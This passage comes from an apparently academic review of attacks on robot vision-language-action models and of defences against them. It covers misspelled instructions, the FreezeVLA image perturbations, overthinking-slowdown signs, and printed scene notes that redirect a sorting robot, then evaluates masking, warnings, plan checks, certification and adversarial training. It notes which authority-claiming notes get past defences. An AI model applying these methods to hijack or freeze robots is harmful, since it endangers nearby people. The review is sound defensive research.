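The rates for direct orders are surprisingly high. On LIBERO-Long, π0.5 carried out the attacker's task in 83.3% of cases when told to, yet tests by Zhan, Shi and their colleagues suggested that its actions on this suite depend largely on the scene. Both results can hold if a clear order for a familiar task overrides the action that the scene would usually prompt, but another team should check this before anyone relies on the figures for this suite.

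An experiment on π0.5 shows that the typing errors take effect mainly through the name of the destination. When researchers replaced the network's internal values for the misspelled name with those for the correct spelling, the first movements no longer headed for the attacker's target. Doing the same for words like "put" or "bowl" made little difference. The misspelling seems to break the name into unfamiliar word fragments, which the network treats as a different place.

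The researchers ran the hardware trials on an SO-100, a small tabletop arm, with π0.5, SmolVLA and GR00T-N1. They trained each model further on 20 tasks, with 50 demonstrations per task, and searched for the altered instructions on the arm itself while a person reset the objects between attempts. They report that success on the original task "collapses" under the altered instruction and that the arm could be steered to the attacker's target.

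This test is harder than the simulation in one way, because the same text had to work with the objects in slightly different positions. But each condition had only 15 trials, and the attacker had already practiced on the same robot.

Text in the scene can also lead a robot to complete the wrong task. Iranmanesh and Liu's household robot, for example, misidentified an object because of a sticker and delivered it.

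### Freezing

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *FreezeVLA* that freezing a robot can be more stable than making it move wrongly. One reason they give is that movement changes the robot's view, which can spoil an attack prepared for one image. A frozen robot keeps seeing nearly the same picture, so the attack is likely to keep working.

The attacker has white-box access to the model but doesn't know what the user will ask for. The attack changes the whole camera image, by at most 4 of the 255 brightness steps in each colour, until the model outputs a token that means "no movement" or that ends its list of actions. The attacker must alter the image after the camera has taken it, so a printed picture would not work.

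An image that freezes the robot for one instruction may fail for another. FreezeVLA therefore alternates between two searches. One swaps words for synonyms to find the instructions that are hardest to freeze, and the other adjusts the image until it works on those as well:

min over *x*′, max over *p*′, of Σ *L*(*x*′, *p*′).

Here *x*′ is the altered image, *p*′ is a reworded instruction, and *L* is a number that falls as the freeze token becomes more likely. The results below are the shares of altered images that left the model consistently paralysed, averaged over the four LIBERO suites.

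| Model | Random noise | Image made for one instruction | Image made for 20 varied instructions | FreezeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpatialVLA | 0% | 20.1% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| OpenVLA | 8.3% | 17.0% | 93.4% | 95.4% |
| π0 | 0% | 2.5% | 49.1% | 59.8% |

FreezeVLA's average of 76.2% is far above the single-instruction attack's, but most of the gain comes from using varied instructions. Searching for difficult synonyms added only 2 to 3 points for SpatialVLA and OpenVLA, and 11 for π0. The last row is probably about π0-FAST, because the original π0 produces continuous movements and has no token to end them.

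Xin Wang and colleagues count images rather than completed runs, and they tested no physical robot. On a real arm, people walking past and changes in the light would change the camera image even while the arm stood still. The best evidence that freezing can last in a closed loop is DURA's white-box patch, which held OpenVLA still for most of each simulated run.

Standing still is often the safest thing a robot can do, so the danger of freezing one depends on what is happening around it. An arm that stops above an empty table harms nobody, but one that stops before taking a pan off a hot stove leaves the pan on the heat. Xin Wang and colleagues mention surgery, production lines and vehicles that stop suddenly in traffic. They also point out that a frozen robot can look as if it has finished or is on standby, so people may take longer to notice the problem. The effect of "no output" also depends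 on the controller. A robot arm that receives changes of position will hold still, but a vehicle that receives speeds might continue at the last speed it received until a timer stops it.

A frozen robot can continue its task when the attack ends, as the arm in DURA's hardware demonstration did. Wrong movements can make recovery harder because they leave objects out of place. In *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026), a model trained with ordinary image variations recovered in only 7.7% of eligible LIBERO-Long runs and 21.4% of LIBERO-Goal runs. It recovered no better than an undefended model.

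Short false warnings can also stop a robot. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, describes a semantic denial-of-service attack that sends a phrase of one to five tokens to the robot's microphone. The attack caused a full stop in up to 98.3% of trials. The survey separates such attacks from slowdowns because the model does no extra computation and promptly outputs a decision to stop.

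### Making the model think too long

A language model produces its answer one token at a time, so a longer answer takes longer. In *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, Han, Wu and Chen (2026) put text in the camera's view that made a vision-language model reason at length. The model's task was to look at a road scene and state a driving decision in one sentence. The text posed a problem unrelated to the scene, and the model went back and forth between the two before it answered.

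In one example, a harmless text of a similar kind led to a 115-token answer in 8.2 seconds, while the attack text led to a 714-token answer in 47.7 seconds. The model generated 14 to 15 tokens a second in both cases, so the delay came from the longer answer.

The researchers searched for effective texts on Gemma 3, predicting from the first 32 tokens of each answer whether the rest would be long. They then tried four texts on 3,000 new road images and three models, and tested a printed sign in an office.

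| Model | Slowdown on road images | Slowdown with printed sign | Added time in the slowest 5% of attacked samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL | 1.15 to 2.24 times | 4.74 times | At least 29.5 s |
| Qwen3-VL | 1.81 to 3.11 times | 2.06 times | At least 69.5 s |
| Gemma 3 | 2.25 to 6.96 times | 2.03 times | At least 36.7 s |

The results for Kimi-VL and Qwen3-VL are the better evidence that an attacker doesn't need access to the target model, because the search never used those models. The study also included a control that many others lack, in which a long text about community classes changed the response time by no more than 4% on 100 images. The slowdown therefore depends on the text's content, not just its presence.

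The size of the effect is less certain. One attack text slowed Kimi-VL by a factor of 4.54 on those 100 images but by a factor of 2.24 on the 3,000 images. The two tests average their results differently, and the delay varied greatly from scene to scene. In the office test, the sign stood just under two metres from the camera, and the researchers took three measurements per model.

Qiang Han and colleagues did not measure the effect on a robot's task. The road scenes were photographs, and the vehicle carrying the camera in the office stood still. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the answer came late, whatever the answer was.

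This attack suits planners and those VLAs that write out their reasoning before they act. OpenVLA and π0 are not vulnerable to it because they do a fixed amount of computation for each output, whatever the scene.

### A decision three seconds late

Suppose a delivery robot drives down a corridor at 1 metre per second. It normally needs half a second to decide that it should brake, and it then slows by 0.5 metres per second every second. From the moment the camera sees an obstacle, the robot travels

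*v*(*t* + Δ*t*) + *v*²/(2*b*)

before it stands still, where *v* is the speed, *t* the normal decision time, Δ*t* the added delay and *b* the braking rate. Without an attack this is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 metres. With a delay of 3 seconds it is 4.5 metres.

The attack delays the correct order to brake by the same amount whether a box is 3 or 5 metres away. At 3 metres, the robot reaches the box after 3 seconds, half a second before the order arrives, and hits it at full speed. At 5 metres, the robot stops half a metre short and nobody notices the attack.

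A robot that halts whenever it waits for its model would not hit the box, but a journey with 20 delayed decisions would take an extra minute. People who are moving would still be a problem, because during each 3-second delay someone walking at 1 metre per second would move 3 metres from where the robot saw them.

At this speed, the robot would travel 30 to 70 metres during the delays in the table above. But a model that takes 8 seconds to answer even without an attack is already too slow to control braking, because the robot travels 8 metres in that time. If the model instead chose routes or jobs while faster software avoided obstacles, the attack would mostly waste time.

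Shorter delays also reduced success in experiments without an attacker. In *VLALagBench*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) made π0.5 wait before each new chunk of actions while its target moved at 0.1 metres per second. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, its success at putting a bowl on a moving plate fell from 71.5% to 40.5%, and its success at picking up a moving bowl fell from 86.5% to 74.0%. When the target barely moved, a delay of 0.2 seconds lowered success by only a few percentage points.

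The plate task is sensitive to delay because the bowl must land within about 3 centimetres of the plate's centre. The plate moves 2 centimetres in a fifth of a second and would move 30 centimetres in 3 seconds.

A delay can also ruin a task in a still scene if the arm keeps executing old commands. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) reports that OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97% to 1% in a pilot test where commands took effect 0.4 seconds late. The fault disappeared when the software waited for the arm to stop before planning again. The robot's behavior during a delay can therefore matter more than the delay's length.

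### What the success rate misses

Wen and colleagues note that in a test suite with a static scene, such as the original LIBERO, slower computation lengthens the task without directly changing its outcome. An attack that added 30 seconds to every decision could leave the success rate unchanged. Step counts don't measure this delay either. SABER's longer action sequences mean the robot took more steps, not that each step took longer to compute.

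| What happens | What the task success rate shows | What would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot drops the bowl | A failure | The success rate itself |
| It puts the bowl in the attacker's chosen place | The same failure | A check of the final scene against the attacker's goal |
| It does its task and also something harmful | A success | A record of everything the robot touched |
| It freezes until time runs out | The same failure | The share of steps without movement |
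| It freezes briefly and then finishes | A success | The longest pause |
| It decides late while the simulator waits | A success | Seconds from image to movement |
| It decides late while the scene moves on | A failure only if the delay spoils the task | Seconds from image to movement, and any collisions |

Frozen and redirected robots both count as failures in the success rate, but an operator has to respond to them differently. Someone has to notice a frozen robot, whereas a redirected one may have handed over a parcel before anyone knows something is wrong.

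## Defences and what they cost

A defence can act on the robot's input, the model itself, the finished plan or the robot's movement. Developers usually test it on existing attacks, but an attacker who knows how the defence works would look for a new attack that gets round it. Blocking existing attacks is therefore weaker evidence of security than it seems. A robot that never moves would also resist most attacks, so a defence is only worth having if the robot still does its job at a reasonable speed.

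### Warning the model about text, or covering it

Samarakoon and colleagues repeated their 20 attacks on the sorting table with each of three defences. The first added a warning to the model's instructions to ignore any text in the scene. The second had the same model check the finished plan in a separate call. The third used software to find the text in the photograph and paint over it in a solid colour before the model received the image. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded with each defence.

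| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Warning | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Second check of the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Text covered | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The warning adds only a few words to each request, but GPT-4o still obeyed two of the notes every time the command stated the full sorting rule. Those 60 trials are half of the roughly 120 attacks that succeeded against GPT-4o despite the warning. An attacker who could try a few notes beforehand would pick one of those two, so the 6.7% average greatly understates the risk.

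Covering the text stopped all 5,400 attacks because the model could no longer read the notes. This defence works only if the software finds the text. The notes were printed, lay flat and faced the camera, and handwriting or a sign seen from the side would be harder to detect. Samarakoon and colleagues did not test attacks optimised against their defences, which they leave to future work.

Covering text also hides labels that the robot needs, because the software runs before anything has determined which words matter. This problem could not show up in the sorting task, where the robot recognised baskets by colour and fruit by shape, so all three defences left performance unchanged in trials with the harmless note. A narrower mask could spare the labels on medicine bottles, but an attacker could then put malicious text on a bottle.

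### Hiding one part of the picture at a time

Covering text does nothing against a wordless patch, and the robot doesn't know where in the picture such a patch might be. Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CertVLA*, deal with this by covering many regions in turn:

1. Cover one region of the picture and compute an action.
2. Keep that region covered, cover every other region in turn as well, and compute an action each time.
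3. If all these actions stay close to the one from step 1, execute that one. Otherwise, start again with a different region.

The regions overlap enough that at least one of them hides any patch up to a set size. One of the actions in step 2 therefore comes from a picture with no patch in it, and the executed action has to agree with it. The test for region *i* is

*d*(*A*ᵢⱼ, *A*ᵢ) ≤ τ · (*Q*ᵢⱼ + ε) for every *j*,

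where *A*ᵢ is the action with region *i* covered, *A*ᵢⱼ the action with regions *i* and *j* covered, and *d* the difference between them. *Q*ᵢⱼ is a typical difference for that pair of regions when there is no attack, τ is a tolerance set on clean runs, and ε is a tiny constant.

The proof holds whatever the patch looks like and however the attacker computed it, so it covers an attacker who knows the defence. It applies only if the patch fits inside a square of the set size in each camera image, and only to runs in which every decision passes the test. If no region passes, the robot executes an action without a guarantee. Passing the test also doesn't mean the action is right. Hui Lu and colleagues can guarantee success only where the robot would complete the task with two regions of its picture covered.

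The method takes a lot of computation. With nine regions, one decision would need 11 predictions if the first region passed and up to 91 if none did. At OpenVLA's speed of about six predictions a second, each movement would take between 2 and 15 seconds, unless several processors shared the work. The method also limits the effect of a small, genuine warning sign, just as it limits the effect of a patch, because a certified action is close to one the robot would have chosen without seeing the sign.

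### Training on attacks

In adversarial training, developers add attacked examples to a model's training data so that it learns to act correctly in spite of them. Xu and colleagues, who developed the EDPA patch, retrained only OpenVLA's vision encoder. They minimised

α · ‖*E*(*v*) − *E*₀(*v*)‖² + (1 − α) · ‖*E*(*v* ⊕ δ) − *E*₀(*v*)‖²,

where *E*₀ is the original encoder, *E* the new one, *v* a picture and *v* ⊕ δ the same picture with a patch. The part weighted by α keeps the encoder's output for normal pictures as it was, so the rest of the model needs no retraining. The other part pulls the output for a patched picture towards the output for the clean one. The patches kept changing during training, so the encoder couldn't simply learn to ignore one of them.

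The table gives OpenVLA's average success rate over the four LIBERO suites.

| Added to the picture | Original encoder | Retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.7% | 73.3% |
| Random noise | 53.3% | 72.9% |
| EDPA patch | 0% | 34.2% |
| Action-discrepancy patch | 2.6% | 21.7% |
| Wrong-direction patch | 2.6% | 38.6% |

Random noise became almost harmless, and the encoder also did better against two kinds of patch it had not been trained on. But most attacked runs still failed, and on LIBERO-Long the three computed patches made 87% to 97% of runs fail. Success on clean runs fell by an average of only 1.5 percentage points, although it fell by 5.3 points on LIBERO-Object and rose by 4.1 on LIBERO-Goal.

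Xu and colleagues don't state whether they computed new patches against the retrained encoder. If they reused the old ones, the 34.2% applies to an attacker with an outdated copy of the model. An attacker with an up-to-date copy would run the same search on the retrained encoder, and might bring task success back towards zero.

Xuancun Lu and colleagues used adversarial training against camera interference. They mixed simulated versions of their six camera attacks into the training data of the same four VLAs. The results under attack below are averages over all six attacks at medium strength, before and after this training.

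| Model | Clean success | Success under interference |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% → 73.7% | 27.7% → 50.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% → 96.4% | 86.6% → 95.8% |
| π0 | 94.2% → 91.8% | 89.5% → 91.9% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% → 85.8% | 82.0% → 84.2% |

OpenVLA gained the most, but its success rate rose unevenly, from almost zero to 44% under blur and only from 42% to 45% under light projection. The researchers put the loss on clean data at about 3%, but the average in their own figures is 1.4 points. The largest loss was on LIBERO-Long, where π0 fell from 85.2% to 77.4%.

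The study tested the retrained models only in simulation and only under medium-strength interference, which had little effect on the three newer models even before retraining. It doesn't show whether retraining would have helped on the real arm, where those models had nearly always failed under camera interference. Training and testing also used the same six kinds of interference, so a new kind might do as much damage as it would have without retraining. The retraining did not cover the microphone attacks.

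### Making the model depend on meaning

For their January 2026 method, Zhan and colleagues combined the steering formula, which amplifies the effect of the instruction, with training on paraphrases. A language model rewrites each training instruction in *K* ways, and the robot's model learns to produce the same action *a* for all of them by minimising

(1/*K*) Σₖ −log *P*(*a* | *o*, *l*ₖ),

where *o* is the robot's observation and *l*ₖ a rewording. The table shows success rates without and with the full method. The upper two rows are averages over four LIBERO suites, and the others come from LIBERO-Goal.

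| Instruction | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.2% → 93.4% | 95.2% → 96.6% |
| 40% of words masked | 42.5% → 85.9% | 82.7% → 92.0% |
| Irrelevant words added | 55.8% → 85.4% | 93.2% → 97.2% |
| Objects described instead of named | 7.4% → 26.8% | 30.4% → 30.2% |
| Irrelevant objects mentioned | 42.4% → 47.0% | 68.6% → 79.0% |

The method fixed much of π0's weakness to reworded instructions but did less for π0.5, which already handled most of them well. Neither model learned to handle roundabout descriptions, such as one that identifies a wine bottle by what people usually pour from it. The training paraphrases and test rewordings came from different language models, so the gains don't depend on one model's writing style.

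Steering roughly doubles the computation, because the robot's model must compute each action both with and without the instruction. Used alone, it lowered π0's success rate with the original instructions from 94.2% to 90.7%. Zhan and colleagues also warn that a steered robot may hesitate after a vague command, although π0's higher success rate with empty instructions is some evidence against this.

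None of these rewordings came from a search against the strengthened model, so the results don't show how well it would resist an attacker like SABER. OpenVLA-OFT followed false spoken commands, which suggests that the method could even help someone who forges an order.

### Comparing the camera with the joints

A patch can mislead a model about where the robot's arm is, but it can't change the angles that the arm's joint sensors report. Wang, Li and Xu (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, use this to detect attacks. From the joint angles, the arm's known shape and the camera's position, their software calculates which squares of the picture should contain the arm. It then examines the vision encoder's output to see which squares look like a robot to the model, and computes

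*D* = √(Σₖ πₖ · *r*ₖ²),

where πₖ is the share of "robot-likeness" in square *k* and *r*ₖ the distance from that square to the nearest one that should contain the arm. If all the robot-likeness lies on the arm, *D* is zero. If 10% of it lies on a patch ten squares away, *D* is √(0.1 × 100), or about 3.2 squares. When *D* passes a threshold, the software hides the squares that contribute most to it, a few at a time, until *D* falls again.

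Their measurements support the suspicion that the model processes patches that look like robot arms as if they were arms. The action-discrepancy patch produced strong robot-like features at its own position, while other patches suppressed the features of the real arm.

Jiahao Wang and colleagues report accurate detection and higher task success, in simulation and on a real arm. They also built two attacks to evade the defence, a test that most of these studies omit. One attack preserved the arm's appearance to the model, and the other kept *D* small. Both did less damage than ordinary patches. This is encouraging, although an outsider with more time might find an attack that better balances damage and concealment.

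The method needs no retraining, but it needs a calibrated camera and trustworthy joint sensors. A camera knocked out of position would also show the arm in an unexpected place, so an alarm would not prove an attack. A written sign does not change how the arm looks, so the check would probably not detect it.

### Checking the plan

The second check in the sorting study runs after the model has chosen an object and a basket. A new call to the same model receives the photograph, the operator's command and the plan, but nothing else from the earlier call. It checks whether the plan follows the command and corrects the plan if it doesn't.

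This defence can fail because the photograph still contains the note, and whatever led the model to write the plan can influence it again. Most of the remaining failures on Gemini involved notes worded as safety or calibration notices, while most on GPT-4o involved notes that claimed authority and included the full sorting rule.

A checker that received only the command and the plan would not be exposed to the note. It could easily reject a plan to use the red basket when the command named the blue one. But it would miss real problems in the scene, such as a basket that is already full. Samarakoon and colleagues did not test this version.

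Each check requires another call to the model, which roughly doubles the computation. That may be acceptable for a planner that makes one decision per object, but OpenVLA and π0 output movements several times a second and have no written plan to check.

### Checking the movement

Zhang, Braunl and colleagues (2024), in *SafeEmbodAI*, defended a simulated robot that used GPT-4o to look for a red can. They combined three measures. An addition to the model's fixed instructions warns that the operator's messages may come from an attacker and tells the model to weigh them against its task. A record of the latest commands and their results goes into every request, because GPT-4o otherwise remembers nothing from the step before and can't tell that a claim about the can's position is false. Finally, a program outside the model approves a straight move of length *d* only if

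ℓ(θ) − |*d*| ≥ *m* for every angle θ between −*r* and *r*,

where ℓ(θ) is the measured distance to the nearest object in direction θ and *m* is a safety margin. With an obstacle 1 metre ahead and a margin of 0.2 metres, the robot may move at most 0.8 metres. If a move fails the test, the model gets up to three more attempts before the mission ends. The program treats every turn as safe.

The table shows the exploration score without and with SafeEmbodAI. A completed trial counts as 1, and a timeout or a crash counts for less.

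| Room | No attack | False instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.76 → 1.00 | 0.56 → 0.79 |
| Fixed obstacles | 0.71 → 0.76 | 0.16 → 0.61 |
| Moving obstacles | 0.35 → 0.78 | 0.25 → 0.32 |
| Fixed and moving obstacles | 0.30 → 0.64 | 0.12 → 0.44 |

The headline 267% improvement is a rise in the score under attack from 0.12 to 0.44. In the same room, the score rose by about as much without an attack, from 0.30 to 0.64, so much of the gain may come from better obstacle avoidance rather than resistance to false instructions. Results from the room with fixed obstacles are better evidence of a defence, because SafeEmbodAI raised the score there by 0.45 under attack and by only 0.05 without one.

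Moving obstacles remained a problem. This may be partly because the distance check uses readings from the moment of the decision, and another robot can drive into the path afterwards. Zhang and colleagues did not test the three measures separately, so the results don't show which of them were effective. Their attacker didn't adapt to the framework, and they acknowledge that the wording of a false instruction can change the outcome considerably.

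In the empty room without an attack, the robot with the framework took 9 steps instead of 7 and used 10,918 tokens instead of 7,977. That is 37% more tokens, though Zhang and colleagues call the increase slight. Under attack, the framework reduced token use because the unprotected robot needed more steps to reach the can.

### Limits on force, speed and workspace

The distance check is a limit that software or hardware enforces whatever the model outputs. Instruct2Act's program enforces another by clamping every position to within the workspace. A controller can also cap the robot's speed, or stop an arm when its motors meet more resistance than expected.

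Such limits work the same way whether a word, a patch or a laser misled the model. They are most useful against collisions and excessive force, which SABER's edited instructions sometimes caused. Knowing about a limit doesn't help an attacker exceed it, unless the attacker can change the setting. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model with control over the robot's safety features could turn them off in response to a false instruction, so the limits belong in a controller that doesn't accept commands from the model.

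Limits cost speed and usefulness. The delivery robot whose order to brake came 3 seconds late travelled 4.5 metres before it stood still. At half the speed it would travel

0.5 × 3.5 + 0.5² / (2 × 0.5) = 2 metres,

and would stop short of a box 3 metres away. But every journey would take twice as long. A low force limit protects someone's hand but may prevent the arm from opening a stiff drawer, and a tight workspace puts some objects out of reach.

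Limits on workspace, speed and force can't stop a robot from putting an object in the wrong bin. Both bins are inside the workspace, and the arm moves at the same speed and grips with the same force whichever bin it uses. A frozen arm also stays within these limits. Detecting a wrong bin requires knowing which one the operator meant, for example by matching a code on the bin with the original order.

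A limit also depends on its sensors. SafeEmbodAI's check would block every straight move if false distance readings showed obstacles everywhere, and would let the robot drive into a wall if they showed a clear path.

### Which defence was tested on which attack

Each filled cell gives the result without the defence and then with it, or describes the result in words where a single figure isn't enough. An empty cell means there is no test to report.

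| Defence | False or altered instructions | Written signs | Patches | Camera interference | Attacker who knew of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about text | | Attack success on GPT-4o 27.0% → 6.7% | | | |
| Covering text | | Attack success on GPT-4o 27.0% → 0% | | | |
| CertVLA | | | Guarantee for certified runs | | Covered by the proof |
| Retrained encoder | | | OpenVLA's success 0% → 34.2% (EDPA) | | |
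| Training on interference | | | | OpenVLA's success 27.7% → 50.9% | |
| Paraphrases and steering | π0's success 42.5% → 85.9% (40% of words masked) | | | | |
| Camera compared with joints | | | Higher task success reported | | Two attacks, both weakened |
| Second check of the plan | | Attack success on GPT-4o 27.0% → 4.1% | | | |
| SafeEmbodAI | Exploration score 0.12 → 0.44 | | | | |
| Force, speed and workspace limits | | | | | |

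Each defence covers only one or two columns, so a developer would have to combine several, and the combination may stop fewer attacks than their separate results suggest. On GPT-4o, the warning failed to stop about 25% of the otherwise successful attacks on the sorting table, and the second check failed to stop about 15%. If the two failed independently, about 4% of those attacks would get past both, and the attack success rate would fall to 1%. But one of the two notes that beat the warning every time was a claim of authority used with the full sorting rule, and the second check failed on the same kind of note with the same command. An attacker who found a note that defeats both would still succeed whenever they used it.
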